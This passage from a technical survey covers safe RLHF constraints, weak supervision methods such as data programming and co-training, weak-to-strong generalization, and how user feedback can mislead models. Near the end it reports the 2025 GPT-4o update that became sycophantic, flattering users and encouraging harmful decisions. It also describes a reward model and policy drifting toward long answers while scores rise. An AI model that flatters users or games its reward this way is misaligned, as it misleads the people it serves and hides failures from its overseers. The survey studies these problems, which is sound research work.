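With an average limit, the model can also offset severe answers by making harmless ones even safer. At these costs, the limit of −3 allows about 4% of answers to be severe. If the cost of the harmless answers fell from −4 to −5, the limit would allow 8%, although nobody benefits from making harmless answers safer.

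One remedy is to judge each answer separately. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a prompt and its answer as safe only if their own cost is zero or less. To turn this into an average that training can use, a developer can replace every negative cost with zero before averaging. The ten severe answers then give an average of 0.20, and no number of harmless answers can bring it down to zero. This standard is strict, though, and it makes the cost model's mistakes matter more, because a single acceptable answer with a positive cost violates it.

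A less strict remedy limits the average over the worst cases, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains the version for rewards, in which training improves the average over the worst share α of answers. The developer has to choose α, and the choice can change the result. In the table, the same answers pass at 10% and fail at 5%. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this kind of training on changing the sentiment of text and avoiding toxic language, and it did better than standard RLHF on both. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text looks to a language model, rose slightly. The experiments used a risk-averse objective without a separate constraint, so they show that training can improve the worst outputs but not that a model can meet a stated limit on them.

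Whether such a limit is achievable may depend on the task. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examined 38 training runs with four types of constraint in simulated navigation, and also tested whether the worst cases could be controlled in simulated walking and similar movement. In the navigation tasks, safe attempts either achieved little or were too rare to make the worst tenth of attempts safer. In the movement tasks, safe attempts were common and successful, so the worst cases could be controlled. Language models may face a similar division. Many questions about medicines have answers that are both safe and useful, but the only safe answer to a request to plan a crime may be a refusal.

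*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the original model's. The trained model must be no more likely than the original to exceed any given level of cost. This prevents a model from offsetting additional severe answers by making harmless ones even safer. But the standard is relative, so a trained model with 1% severe answers could pass if the original had 2%.

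Chittepu and colleagues deal with a different uncertainty, which is that a model may meet the limit only on the sample of prompts used to train it. They set some prompts aside and train the model against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost. They then test it on the reserved prompts and accept it only if the following upper bound is no higher than the limit:

average cost + t × standard deviation / √(number of answers)

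Here t depends on the required confidence and is about 1.65 for 95%. If a model's answers had an average cost of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 2, the bound on 1,000 answers would be +0.004, and the model would narrowly fail a limit of zero. On 2,000 answers the bound would be −0.03, and the model would pass. If a model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the original model. The researchers applied the method to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They report that it produced models within the limit with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness more than earlier methods.

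The guarantee covers only the average cost, as measured by the cost model, on prompts like those in the test. The second row of the table shows that high confidence in an average doesn't rule out severe answers. A developer could apply the same test to a different quantity, such as the share of answers with a positive cost.

All these methods also have to sample severe answers before they can make them rarer. If a model gives a severe answer once in 10,000 times and training samples 1,000 answers per update, about nine in ten updates will include none. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of ordinary RLHF, and also of CVaR methods that sample directly from the model. It proposes training a second sampler to produce low-reward answers more often, so that the main model gets more updates from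 its rare failures.

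## Feedback as a second model in later systems

The other idea from 2009 was to turn feedback into a simple classifier that labels data for the main model. Later systems kept this arrangement but built the classifier from short programs, written explanations, prompts to a language model, or people's comparisons of answers. None of these systems has the two independent views that Blum and Mitchell assumed, so for each we need another reason to expect that the main model won't just learn the classifier's mistakes.

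### Rules that check one another

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name in which people write labelling functions, small programs that label an example or abstain. The user feedback classifier of 2009 gave every listed word the same vote, whereas data programming estimates how accurate each function is and weights its votes accordingly. It makes these estimates from how often the functions agree, without labelled examples.

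The simplest version assumes that the rules make their mistakes independently, given the true class. Suppose two folders are equally common, and rules A and B are right with probabilities a and b. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(A and B agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which rearranges to:

2 × P(A and B agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Two rules give one equation with two unknowns, but adding a third rule, C, gives three equations with three unknowns. In this invented example, every rule votes on every message.

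| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 58% | 0.16 |
| B and C | 56% | 0.12 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only A's accuracy:

2a − 1 = √(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8

Rule A is therefore right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 60% for C. If A votes for Personal while B and C vote for Enron News, the odds of Personal are 9 / (4 × 1.5), or 1.5, so the main model trains on the message as 60% Personal, whereas a majority vote would choose Enron News. Ratner and colleagues instead search for the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable, which gives the same answer here and also handles abstentions.

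The method fails if the rules share their mistakes. Suppose B and C are two versions of one rule that is 60% accurate, so they always agree, and each agrees with A 58% of the time. The formula then gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A 58%. To prevent this, users can declare that two rules are similar or that one corrects another. The method also has to assume that the rules are more accurate than guessing, because three good rules have the same agreement rates as three rules that are wrong as often as the good ones are right.

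The rules take the place of co-training's views. There can be more than two rules, and the user can state how they depend on each other. But training goes only one way, from the rules to the main model, which never corrects them.

The theory's second assumption is that, given the rules' votes, the rest of the message provides no further information about its class. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object that if this were true, there would be no point in training a main model.

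Ratner and colleagues tested data programming on three tasks that involve finding relations in text, such as which genetic mutations cause which traits. It raised F1 by 0.005 to 0.049 over a baseline that applied the same rules in a fixed order and used the label from the first rule that matched. In the news task, the rules conflicted on only 0.15% of examples, so most of the improvement there probably came from giving less weight to labels from weak rules, and little from resolving conflicts.

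A majority vote would have been a harder comparison. According to Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, most ways of combining rules do not significantly beat a majority vote once the main model has been trained. The main benefit may therefore be that people can write rules quickly. In a user study with *Snorkel* (2017), a system built on data programming, subject-matter experts built models 2.8 times faster than by hand labelling, and their models performed 45.5% better on average than models from seven hours of hand labelling.

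### Explanations turned into rules

Writing a labelling function requires some programming. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) let people write ordinary sentences instead, which are closer to the feedback in the think-aloud study. For example, an annotator might label two people in a news story as married and add, "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2."

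A parser with about 200 hand-written templates turns each sentence into every rule it could mean. For example, "right before person 2" could mean immediately before, or to the right of something. The program discards any rule that mislabels the example it came from, then any that labels all the data the same way or duplicates another rule. On the marriage task, 30 explanations produced 156 candidate rules, of which 10% were correct readings. After filtering, 19 remained, of which 84% were correct. Data programming then combines their votes to label thousands of examples for the main model.

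The table gives the main model's F1 after training on 30 explanations or on different numbers of labels.

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | 300 labels | 1,000 labels | 3,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples in news | 0.501 | 0.159 | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.418 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 0.423 | 0.326 | 0.375 | 0.419 | 0.445 |
| Proteins and kinases | 0.473 | 0.421 | 0.510 | 0.576 | – |

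Hancock and colleagues describe the method as 5 to 100 times faster, but this compares the number of explanations with the number of labels. Thirty explanations took as long to collect as 60 labels, so the saving in time is about half as large: more than fiftyfold on the marriage task, but only about 2.5-fold on the protein task. With enough labels, ordinary training overtakes the explanations on every task. On the marriage task, this took 10,000 labels, which gave an F1 of 0.550.

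The study also compared two uses of the same explanations. Using the rules as extra features for a model trained on labelled examples gave an average F1 of 0.371, while using them to label unlabelled data gave 0.466. With perfect parsing, the scores were 0.423 and 0.468. The main model also scored higher than the combined rules that labelled its training data, at 0.466 against 0.423, because it learned useful phrases that nobody had mentioned, such as "could produce a" between a chemical and a disease. Stumpf and colleagues wanted this advantage from user co-training.

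The results look better than an ordinary user could expect, for two reasons. The chemical explanations were English translations of existing programs. The researchers also tuned every method on between 773 and 2,796 labelled examples, which a person with only 30 explanations would not have.

### Learning where a rule applies

Data programming gives each rule a single accuracy, but a rule may be more accurate on some inputs than on others. "Highly recommend" usually signals a positive review, but not in "I would highly recommend this phone if it weren't for their poor service." *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars* (Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) trains a second network alongside the main model to predict where each rule applies.

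The user labels an example and then generalises it into a rule. The method assumes that the rule is right for examples sufficiently similar to that one, and that it errs by reaching too far. For each unlabelled example that matches the rule, training adds this loss:

loss = −log[1 − r(1 − p)]

Here r is the rule network's probability that the rule applies, and p is the main model's probability for the rule's label.

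| r | p | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.93 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The loss is large only when the rule network assigns high confidence to the rule and the main model's prediction differs from the rule's label. Training can reduce the loss by adjusting either model, so each affects how the other learns. Labelled examples train the main model directly and also train the rule network to reject a rule wherever its label is wrong.

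The biggest gain came from a task with six types of question. The researchers labelled 68 questions and spent 90 minutes turning them into rules, one per question. The rules matched 95% of the unlabelled questions, but only 64% of the labels they assigned were right. A classifier trained on the 68 labels alone was 72.9% accurate. Adding the rules' majority-vote labels lowered this by 1.4 percentage points, while joint training raised it by 11.7. Ignoring rules that the rule network rejected raised the precision of the rest to 98%.

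On the other four datasets, joint training gained between 0.8 and 4.2 points. It had the largest gain on every dataset except census records, where it gained 1.7 points and a method that reweights noisy labels gained 2.9. Awasthi and colleagues also tried posterior regularization with the same rules, but it did worse than training on the labels alone on four of the five datasets. This suggests that a constraint that treats poor rules as reliable is worse than no constraint.

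Linking each rule to its original example mattered little. Without the links, accuracy on the questions fell by only 0.7 points, and the score on spam messages rose slightly. Most of the benefit evidently came from training the two networks together. The researchers used 500 labelled questions for tuning, far more than the 68 in the training set.

### Co-training with a prompt

A prompt is another way to tell a program in ordinary language what to look for. *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* (Lang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) uses a prompted language model as one of the two classifiers in co-training and DeBERTa, a much smaller pre-trained network, as the other. Each classifier labels examples for the other, so this method is closer to the original algorithm than user co-training was.

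In one version, the large model was T0, which has 3 billion parameters. Co-training kept these fixed and adjusted only a "soft prompt", a block of 40,960 numbers placed before the text. In each of five rounds, the two classifiers exchanged their most confident labels, which covered half of the unlabelled data in the first round and a further tenth in each later round. Unlike Blum and Mitchell's algorithm, this one discards the old pseudo-labels in each round and assigns new ones, so an early mistake can be corrected later.

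Both classifiers take the same text as input, so their views are far from independent. The method relies instead on them differing enough to correct each other. The table shows T0's accuracy on three tasks.

| Task | Prompt only | After co-training | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 68.9% | 87.0% | 90.6% |
| CB (a similar task with three answers) | 58.9% | 67.9% | 80.4% |
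| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 56.4% | 49.1% | 86.9% |

On RTE, unlabelled data closed most of the gap to full training. On BoolQ, co-training made the model worse because the first labels were too poor. The error rates on the two classes added up to 0.93 after one round and 0.98 after the next. Blum and Mitchell's proof requires a sum below 1, and the amount of data needed grows rapidly as the sum approaches 1.

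Co-training failed on CB in a different way. DeBERTa's first batch of labels was 98% accurate, but it left only 112 examples for training T0's soft prompt. The soft prompt overfitted to them, so T0's next labels were worse. DeBERTa then learned from those labels, and the two classifiers ended up making almost identical predictions.

The researchers couldn't adjust GPT-3, the other large model they used, so they trained a small model to combine and correct its answers to four prompts. Co-training raised the small model's accuracy by 1.1 to 6.7 points on three tasks. On RTE, DeBERTa reached 67.4% with co-training and 67.2% when it trained on GPT-3's combined answers without supplying labels in return. Two-way training added more on the other tasks, although the one-way version also combined the answers differently. These models are long outdated, but a developer using a newer one still has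 to check that its first labels are good enough and that the two classifiers remain different.

### Weak teachers and strong students

The user feedback classifier was much simpler than the main model it taught. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the same imbalance on a much larger scale. They were concerned that people may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully evaluate. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those new labels, but didn't use the larger model to train the smaller one.

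They measured success against the same large model trained on correct labels:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model with correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half on language tasks. An extra term in the loss that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer when the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

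Instead of independent views, this method assumes that the student has already learned a good deal about the task in pre-training, so the labels only have to indicate which of the things it has learned are wanted. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their experiment too easy. The large model was pre-trained on data from people, which already included human-level answers, but there may be no such examples for a task beyond human ability. A future model may also be good at imitating human mistakes, and could learn its supervisors' errors along with their intentions.

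### When a student corrects its teacher

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan explain the effect with an expansion condition, which extends the idea that Balcan and colleagues used for co-training. Their test case is similar to the user feedback classifier. A rule labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", labels it negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and leaves it unlabelled if the counts are equal.

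The rule mislabels "an incredible waste of time", but it would label the same review correctly if it were paraphrased with "horrible". If the student gives paraphrases the same label, it can't copy the mistake without contradicting the rule's correct label on the other version. Fitting the teacher's mistakes therefore makes the student less accurate elsewhere in its training data.

The expansion constant c measures how far correct answers spread in this way. If c is 0.8 and the student is right on 90% of the correctly labelled negative reviews, then paraphrases of those reviews reach at least 72% of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always treats paraphrases alike, the theorem gives:

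student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α(1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the teacher's error rate in one class. Suppose α is 20% and the student disagrees with the teacher on 20% of the examples. The bound is 10% if c is 1, 16% if c is 0.8, and 25% if c is 0.5, so c must be above two-thirds to guarantee an improvement. A further term raises the bound if the student sometimes labels paraphrases differently.

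The researchers tested this on IMDb reviews, using a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a network that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The table covers reviews the rule labelled. The student's error is the worst of five runs.

| True class | Measured c | Rule's error | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

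The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones, as expected from the bounds. On reviews that the rule left unlabelled, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, much better than guessing. The evidence is limited to one dataset and a rule with two words, and the researchers estimated c with a search that could have missed the worst cases.

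The choice of student matters as much as the rule. A word-count classifier can match this teacher perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", in which case it learns nothing else.

Other researchers describe the source of the improvement differently. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes it to "overlap" examples, which contain both a pattern simple enough for the teacher and a harder one that only the student can use. In the email example, a message with the user's word "weekend" can teach the main model about "visit" in the same way. A related line of theory, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) reviews, uses this inequality:

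student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder. As in Wang and Zhou's analysis of co-training, a student that copies its teacher exactly gains nothing. But the paper notes that these analyses often assume the student can represent the correct answer, and that they don't explain why the student usually has to be larger than the teacher.

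*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) observes that earlier theories assume the student has some advantage, such as more capacity, stronger regularisation or early stopping. It argues that a limit shared by teacher and student can suffice if it is tight enough to block the teacher's errors but loose enough to let the correct pattern through.

Some results are negative. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, training a model briefly on weak labels does not lead to the correct answer, no matter how much data is available. The original model and the weak labels are both biased, and no mixture of the two generally removes the bias. This is compatible with Burns and colleagues' experiments, since a student can beat its teacher and still converge to a wrong answer. The paper proposes an alternative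 that has better theoretical properties but is impractical. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a proof by Wu and Sahai that, in one simple setting, the student can go from generalising well to guessing at random, depending on how expressive the two models are.

Most of these theories and tests also use clean data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers and unlabelled data that share a shortcut because some groups are under-represented. It proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, which would presumably help only if the student's confidence doesn't come from the same shortcut. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a strong model could also pick up a weak teacher's harmful aims, but does not test this.

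### Reward models that label their own data

RLHF has the same structure as user co-training, with the reward model in place of the user feedback classifier. The emails in an inbox stay the same when the model changes, but in RLHF the language model writes the answers that the reward model scores, so changing the language model also changes the reward model's inputs.

Human comparisons are expensive, so some researchers train the reward model itself on unlabelled ones. *SURF* (2022) did this for simulated agents, using pairs of short clips of their behaviour. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) applies the idea to language models in four steps:

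1. Train a reward model on the comparisons that people have labelled.
2. Use it to predict the preferred answer in each unlabelled pair.
3. Keep only the predictions above a confidence threshold.
4. Retrain on the human labels and the kept predictions together, and repeat.

According to the paper, without the threshold the final model would perform no better than the first. The method is self-training, with no second classifier to check the model's predictions against, so it depends on the confident predictions being right.

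The threshold can make a mistake in the reward model worse. Suppose people care only whether an answer is correct, but the reward model has learned to add 3 points for correctness and 2.5 for length, and the threshold is 90%.

| Pair of answers | Score gap | Confidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or wrong, same length | 3.0 | 95% | Yes |
| Long or short, equally correct | 2.5 | 92% | Yes |
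| Correct and long, or wrong and short | 5.5 | 99.6% | Yes |
| Correct and short, or wrong and long | 0.5 | 62% | No |

The threshold removes exactly the pairs in which correctness and length conflict. In the remaining pairs, the preferred answer is always both the correct one and the longer one. If these pairs greatly outnumber the human labels, retraining does little to make the model weight correctness more heavily than length.

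The language model then learns to write long answers. Once nearly all its answers are long, few new pairs differ in length, so they provide almost no evidence that the reward model overvalues length. Scores rise and the two models appear to work well together, but both have moved away from what people wanted. Only new human judgements or some other outside check would reveal the problem.

*GRAM-R²* (2025) trains a reward model to give reasons for its preferences and then to label its own data. It calls the spread of errors from noisy pseudo-labels a principal challenge and adds a step to clean them. *DC-W2S* (2026) trains models that score each step of reasoning in biology, and also selects which of its weak labels to learn from. Such filters can remove labels that look doubtful, but the harmful labels in the example above were the confident ones.

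*Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model and the language model together, and uses a fixed rule for checking answers to limit the reward model's drift. For each question with a known answer, the language model writes several responses. The reward model scores them, and training favours responses that score above the group's average. The rule then picks a response with a correct final answer, and another language model writes an incorrect version of it. The reward model trains on this pair, which keeps its scores tied to the rule as the language model changes.

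The averaging cancels any general inflation of scores but not a preference for one style, so the rule has to correct that preference, which it can do only where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. The reward model also learns about errors from another model's deliberate mistakes, which may differ from the language model's own. Advice and conversation have no such rule, so people have to judge new answers as the language model changes, as they did in each of the three rounds of Safe RLHF.

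## When the feedback is mistaken, incomplete or contradictory

Constraints and second classifiers both use a person's feedback whether or not it is right. The feedback may be false, or it may be true of the message in front of the user but not of the folder as a whole. It may also be true but something the model has already learned, or it may contradict other feedback.

Suppose a naive Bayes classifier is trained on 20 messages from each of two folders, Personal and Enron News. The user calls each word in the table below a sign of Personal, but has also called "meeting" a sign of Enron News. The constraint requires a weight of at least 0.4. The second classifier follows the 2008 rule and adds ten unfiled messages that contain the word, all labelled Personal. Half of the unfiled mail belongs in each folder, and it uses the words at the same rates as the filed mail.

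| Fault | Word | Messages with it (Personal / Enron News) | Weight before | With the constraint | With ten pseudo-labels | Wrong pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | "agenda" | 2 / 8 | −1.39 | +0.40 | 0 | 8 |
| True of one message | "flight" | 4 / 4 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.85 | 5 |
| Already learned | "dinner" | 8 / 2 | +1.39 | +1.39 | +1.79 | 2 |
| Contradictory | "meeting" | 5 / 5 | 0 | No solution | 0 | None added |

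The constraint distorts the weight of "agenda" more, making the word a sign of the wrong folder. The pseudo-labels only cancel the word's weight, but eight of the ten are wrong, so the model also learns to associate the other words in those eight Enron News messages with Personal. The 2009 rule would exclude many of these messages, because naive Bayes would correctly classify them as Enron News.

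The user who links "flight" to Personal is right about their sister's message but forgets that colleagues also write about flights. Filing the message in Personal would have been enough. A constraint on "flight" combined with the sister's address would come closer to what the user meant, but naive Bayes has no weight for that combination unless the developer adds one.

"Dinner" already satisfies the constraint, so nothing changes, but the second classifier treats the remark as ten new observations. It raises the word's weight, although "dinner" is no more typical of Personal than before. If the user named "dinner" because the program had just highlighted it, the model has in effect counted its own evidence twice.

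The two remarks about "meeting" stop the constraint solver but cancel each other out unnoticed in the second classifier. Sometimes a user's remarks contradict each other because the user has changed their mind about what belongs in a folder, not because they made a mistake. The later remark should then replace the earlier one, but neither 2009 algorithm takes account of when the user made a remark.

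A program can't tell from these counts alone whether a remark is false. If the first 40 messages happened to be unusual, a true remark about "agenda" would look the same as a false one, and correcting for an unusual sample is one of the main reasons to ask for rich feedback.

### Decisions made one word at a time

People usually give feedback on one word or one message without seeing its effect on everything else. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested how such feedback affects a model. They recruited 25 people who had taken a machine-learning course or built models. Each received a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, trained on 400 film reviews to distinguish praise from criticism.

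Each participant saw 56 of the model's roughly 6,460 words and phrases, one at a time, and chose whether to keep each one. Beside it, the program showed the model's F1 score on 100 other reviews with and without that word or phrase. The program retrained the model after every removal.

Average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on those 100 reviews, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 reviews not used for feedback. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.230), so the experiment shows that the participants' work didn't improve performance on the larger set, but provides only weak evidence that it did harm.

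Participants paid limited attention to the scores. They removed 28 words on average, and the scores supported removing 14 of these, compared with about 13 expected by chance. In a related experiment, the researchers showed 100 crowd workers invented scores, some of them absurd. One pair implied that dropping "amazing" would raise the model's score from 52 to 94. The workers' decisions depended about three times as much on how positive or negative a word sounded as on the score. Relying on prior knowledge protects people from a misleading score, but a correct score may also fail to change a mistaken belief.

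Wu and colleagues then simulated 97,200 editing sessions on film reviews, tweets and spam. None of the three strategies they tried had a significant overall effect in either direction. One started with the most badly misclassified document and changed words until the model got it right. The researchers had expected this one to do worst, because it fixes single cases. The amount of data mattered more than the strategy. Editing helped slightly with 500 documents for training and development, and hurt with 5,000.

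These results cover one kind of feedback, in which a person decides to keep or delete a word and the model always applies that decision. Wu and colleagues suggest that treating the decisions as soft constraints might limit the damage.

Explanations can make feedback less independent of the model. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) studied people who labelled examples while seeing the model's explanations. The explanations helped them judge how far to trust the model and give richer feedback, but also increased mental effort and produced anchoring, in which people's judgements drift towards the model's. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (Ghai, 2023) also reports the study, in which the labellers were crowd workers. If a program treats an anchored person's agreement with the model as new evidence, it repeats the mistake with "dinner".

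### Correct feedback that doesn't correct the answer

Written feedback to a language model can convey much more than a list of words, but it may still be incomplete. In *What if you said that differently?*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked people to repair wrong answers from gpt-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. The model first wrote a rationale for a question about a passage, then answered from the rationale alone. Participants knew the correct answer but could not reveal it. They had to locate the error, describe it and suggest a specific edit. For medical questions, the researchers recruited healthcare workers.

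The researchers compared five formats for the rationale, such as annotated quotations and a list of smaller questions. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five.

| Questions | Revised rationale incorporated the feedback | New answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| General reading | 49–58% | 30–39% |
| Medical reading | 56–71% | 9–20% |

In many cases the model made the requested change and still gave a wrong answer. The person may have corrected only one of several errors, or the model may have failed to draw the right conclusion from a good rationale. The study put the feedback in a prompt instead of retraining the model, so it doesn't show what effect the feedback would have had as constraints or pseudo-labels. It does show that whether the model follows a correction and whether that fixes the problem should be measured separately.

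### Whether giving feedback increases trust

The studies disagree about how feedback affects trust, so a drop in trust may not be a reliable warning that people have corrected a system badly.

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments with 180 people each. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a naive Bayes model had classified as being about hockey or baseball. Some saw the three most influential words highlighted. Participants either gave no feedback, corrected or confirmed the label, or named three important words. The model was about 76% accurate in one experiment and 95% in the other. The researchers never used the feedback to update the model.

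With the weaker model, the chance to give feedback reduced frustration and increased trust, while explanations did the opposite. Explanations without any way to respond were especially frustrating. With the stronger model, asking people which words were important without showing them an explanation reduced trust. People generally expected the model to improve, even if they had given it no feedback.

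By contrast, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that giving feedback to a simulated program that detected objects in images lowered users' trust in the program and their estimates of its accuracy, whether or not it improved.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) suggests an explanation for the conflict. Correcting an objective error, such as a box drawn around something that isn't a face, may make the error more memorable. Choosing the most important words in a text is partly a matter of opinion, so it may feel more like teaching the program to think as the user does.

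The paper tests this with three experiments, in which the program was always 80% accurate.

| Task | People | Effect of more detailed feedback on trust | Estimated accuracy over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faces in images | 107 | Not significant | Fell |
| Classifying textbook passages | 144 | Not significant | Rose |
| The same passages, in varied order | 94 | Not significant | Rose |

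The paper's abstract states that feedback lowered trust in the objective task, but the test of trust in the face experiment found no significant effect. However, people who redrew the boxes perceived a greater decline in the program than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. The face experiment reused data from 2020 for two of its four groups, so it is not an independent confirmation.

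The tasks differ in more than objectivity. One used images and the other used text with the important words highlighted. No experiment randomly assigned people to an objective or a subjective version of the same task. Smith-Renner and colleagues' results also fit the explanation poorly. Half of the people who gave feedback in their study only corrected or confirmed labels, which is an objective task, yet feedback increased trust in the weaker model.

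Timing may also matter, because Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the model would use their feedback after the 20 emails, and asked about trust before anyone could see whether it had. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the 2020 study found lower trust even when the program improved. A user's impression is also a poor test of whether feedback worked, since estimates of accuracy rose or fell in the 2026 experiments while the real accuracy stayed at 80%.

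### Feedback that works against the person who gives it

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them even when doing so could harm them, for example by validating their doubts or encouraging impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's account, published that May, describes several changes to the model's training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

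OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning on a combination of reward signals. This was neither of the two 2009 methods, because OpenAI did not turn the ratings into constraints or label unlabelled examples with a user feedback classifier.

The episode is still relevant to both methods because the ratings may have contained none of the four faults. A user who gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up may have liked it. The mistake was to treat approval as a measure of whether the answer served the user. A constraint requiring a minimum average rating would have encouraged the same behaviour, as would a second classifier trained to predict ratings. To prevent it, a developer needs separate evidence about sycophancy, just as Safe RLHF needed separate judgements of harm.

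### What the remedies assume

Weighting feedback by its reliability requires an estimate of how often the person is right. Suppose a word occurs in 40% of the messages in one folder and 10% in the other, but it isn't known which folder has the higher rate. A remark from someone who is right four times out of five favours the folder they name by 4 to 1. A message containing the word favours the folder it is filed in by the same ratio, so the remark should count as much as one message. The 2009 constraint lets the remark outweigh any number of messages, and user co-training counts it as up to ten messages.

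It is hard to establish that a person is right four times out of five. If eight of their last ten remarks proved correct, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A program can estimate reliability without labels by comparing several sources, as data programming does, but this assumes that the sources don't share mistakes. A user who is anchored to the model's answers shares the model's mistakes. Skill at one kind of feedback also may not carry over to another. In the 2008 email study, one student was good at filing messages but chose words that ruined the classifier.

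Pooling people's answers works if their errors are independent. If each person is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But all five must be answering the same question, which is doubtful when the question is what belongs in a folder called Personal. Pooling also can't remove a bias that everyone shares. Collecting more thumbs-up ratings gives a more precise estimate of which answers people like, without bringing it any closer to which answers are good for them.

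Testing each change on labelled examples kept out of training would catch many false remarks. But the user may not have those labels, and the test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. Participants in Wu and colleagues' experiment had this kind of check after every decision, but their gains didn't carry over to new reviews. The researchers therefore recommend a final test set that plays no part in the feedback, and suggest methods that make a development set safer to reuse.

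A held-out test also fails if it measures the wrong thing. If a user deliberately changed what a folder was for, a test based on old labels would count against them. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before it released the sycophantic update. Its offline evaluations and small user trials had favoured the update, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

Previewing a change lets the user judge its effects before the program applies it. This suits user co-training especially well, because the program can show the ten messages it would add. In the "agenda" example, the user would see eight work messages about to be added to Personal. Any labels the user confirmed would no longer be guesses. A constraint produces no such list, so the program would have to train a second model and show the messages that the two models file differently. If there were hundreds,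 it could show a random sample.

Previews rely on people judging whole messages better than they choose words, and on their taking the time to look. Some evidence suggests that people reconsider when they can. In the 2008 study by Stumpf and colleagues, students revised 75.2% of their folder choices and 9% of their keyword changes before applying them. The program also had a panel that estimated the benefits and risks of their changes, but it appeared only after they had filed a message. Eight of the 43 students mentioned it afterwards.

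Undo helps only if the user notices the damage and knows which remark caused it, and the students rarely used it. Undoing a remark is simpler with constraints, because the program can delete the constraint and solve the problem again to get the model it would have had without that remark. In user co-training, the program must have recorded which pseudo-labels came from the remark. Under the 2009 rule, deleting those labels is not enough, because the model trained on them was also used to choose later batches, so the program would have to select those batches again. Restoring a saved copy of the earlier model avoids this work but also discards any good feedback the user has given since.
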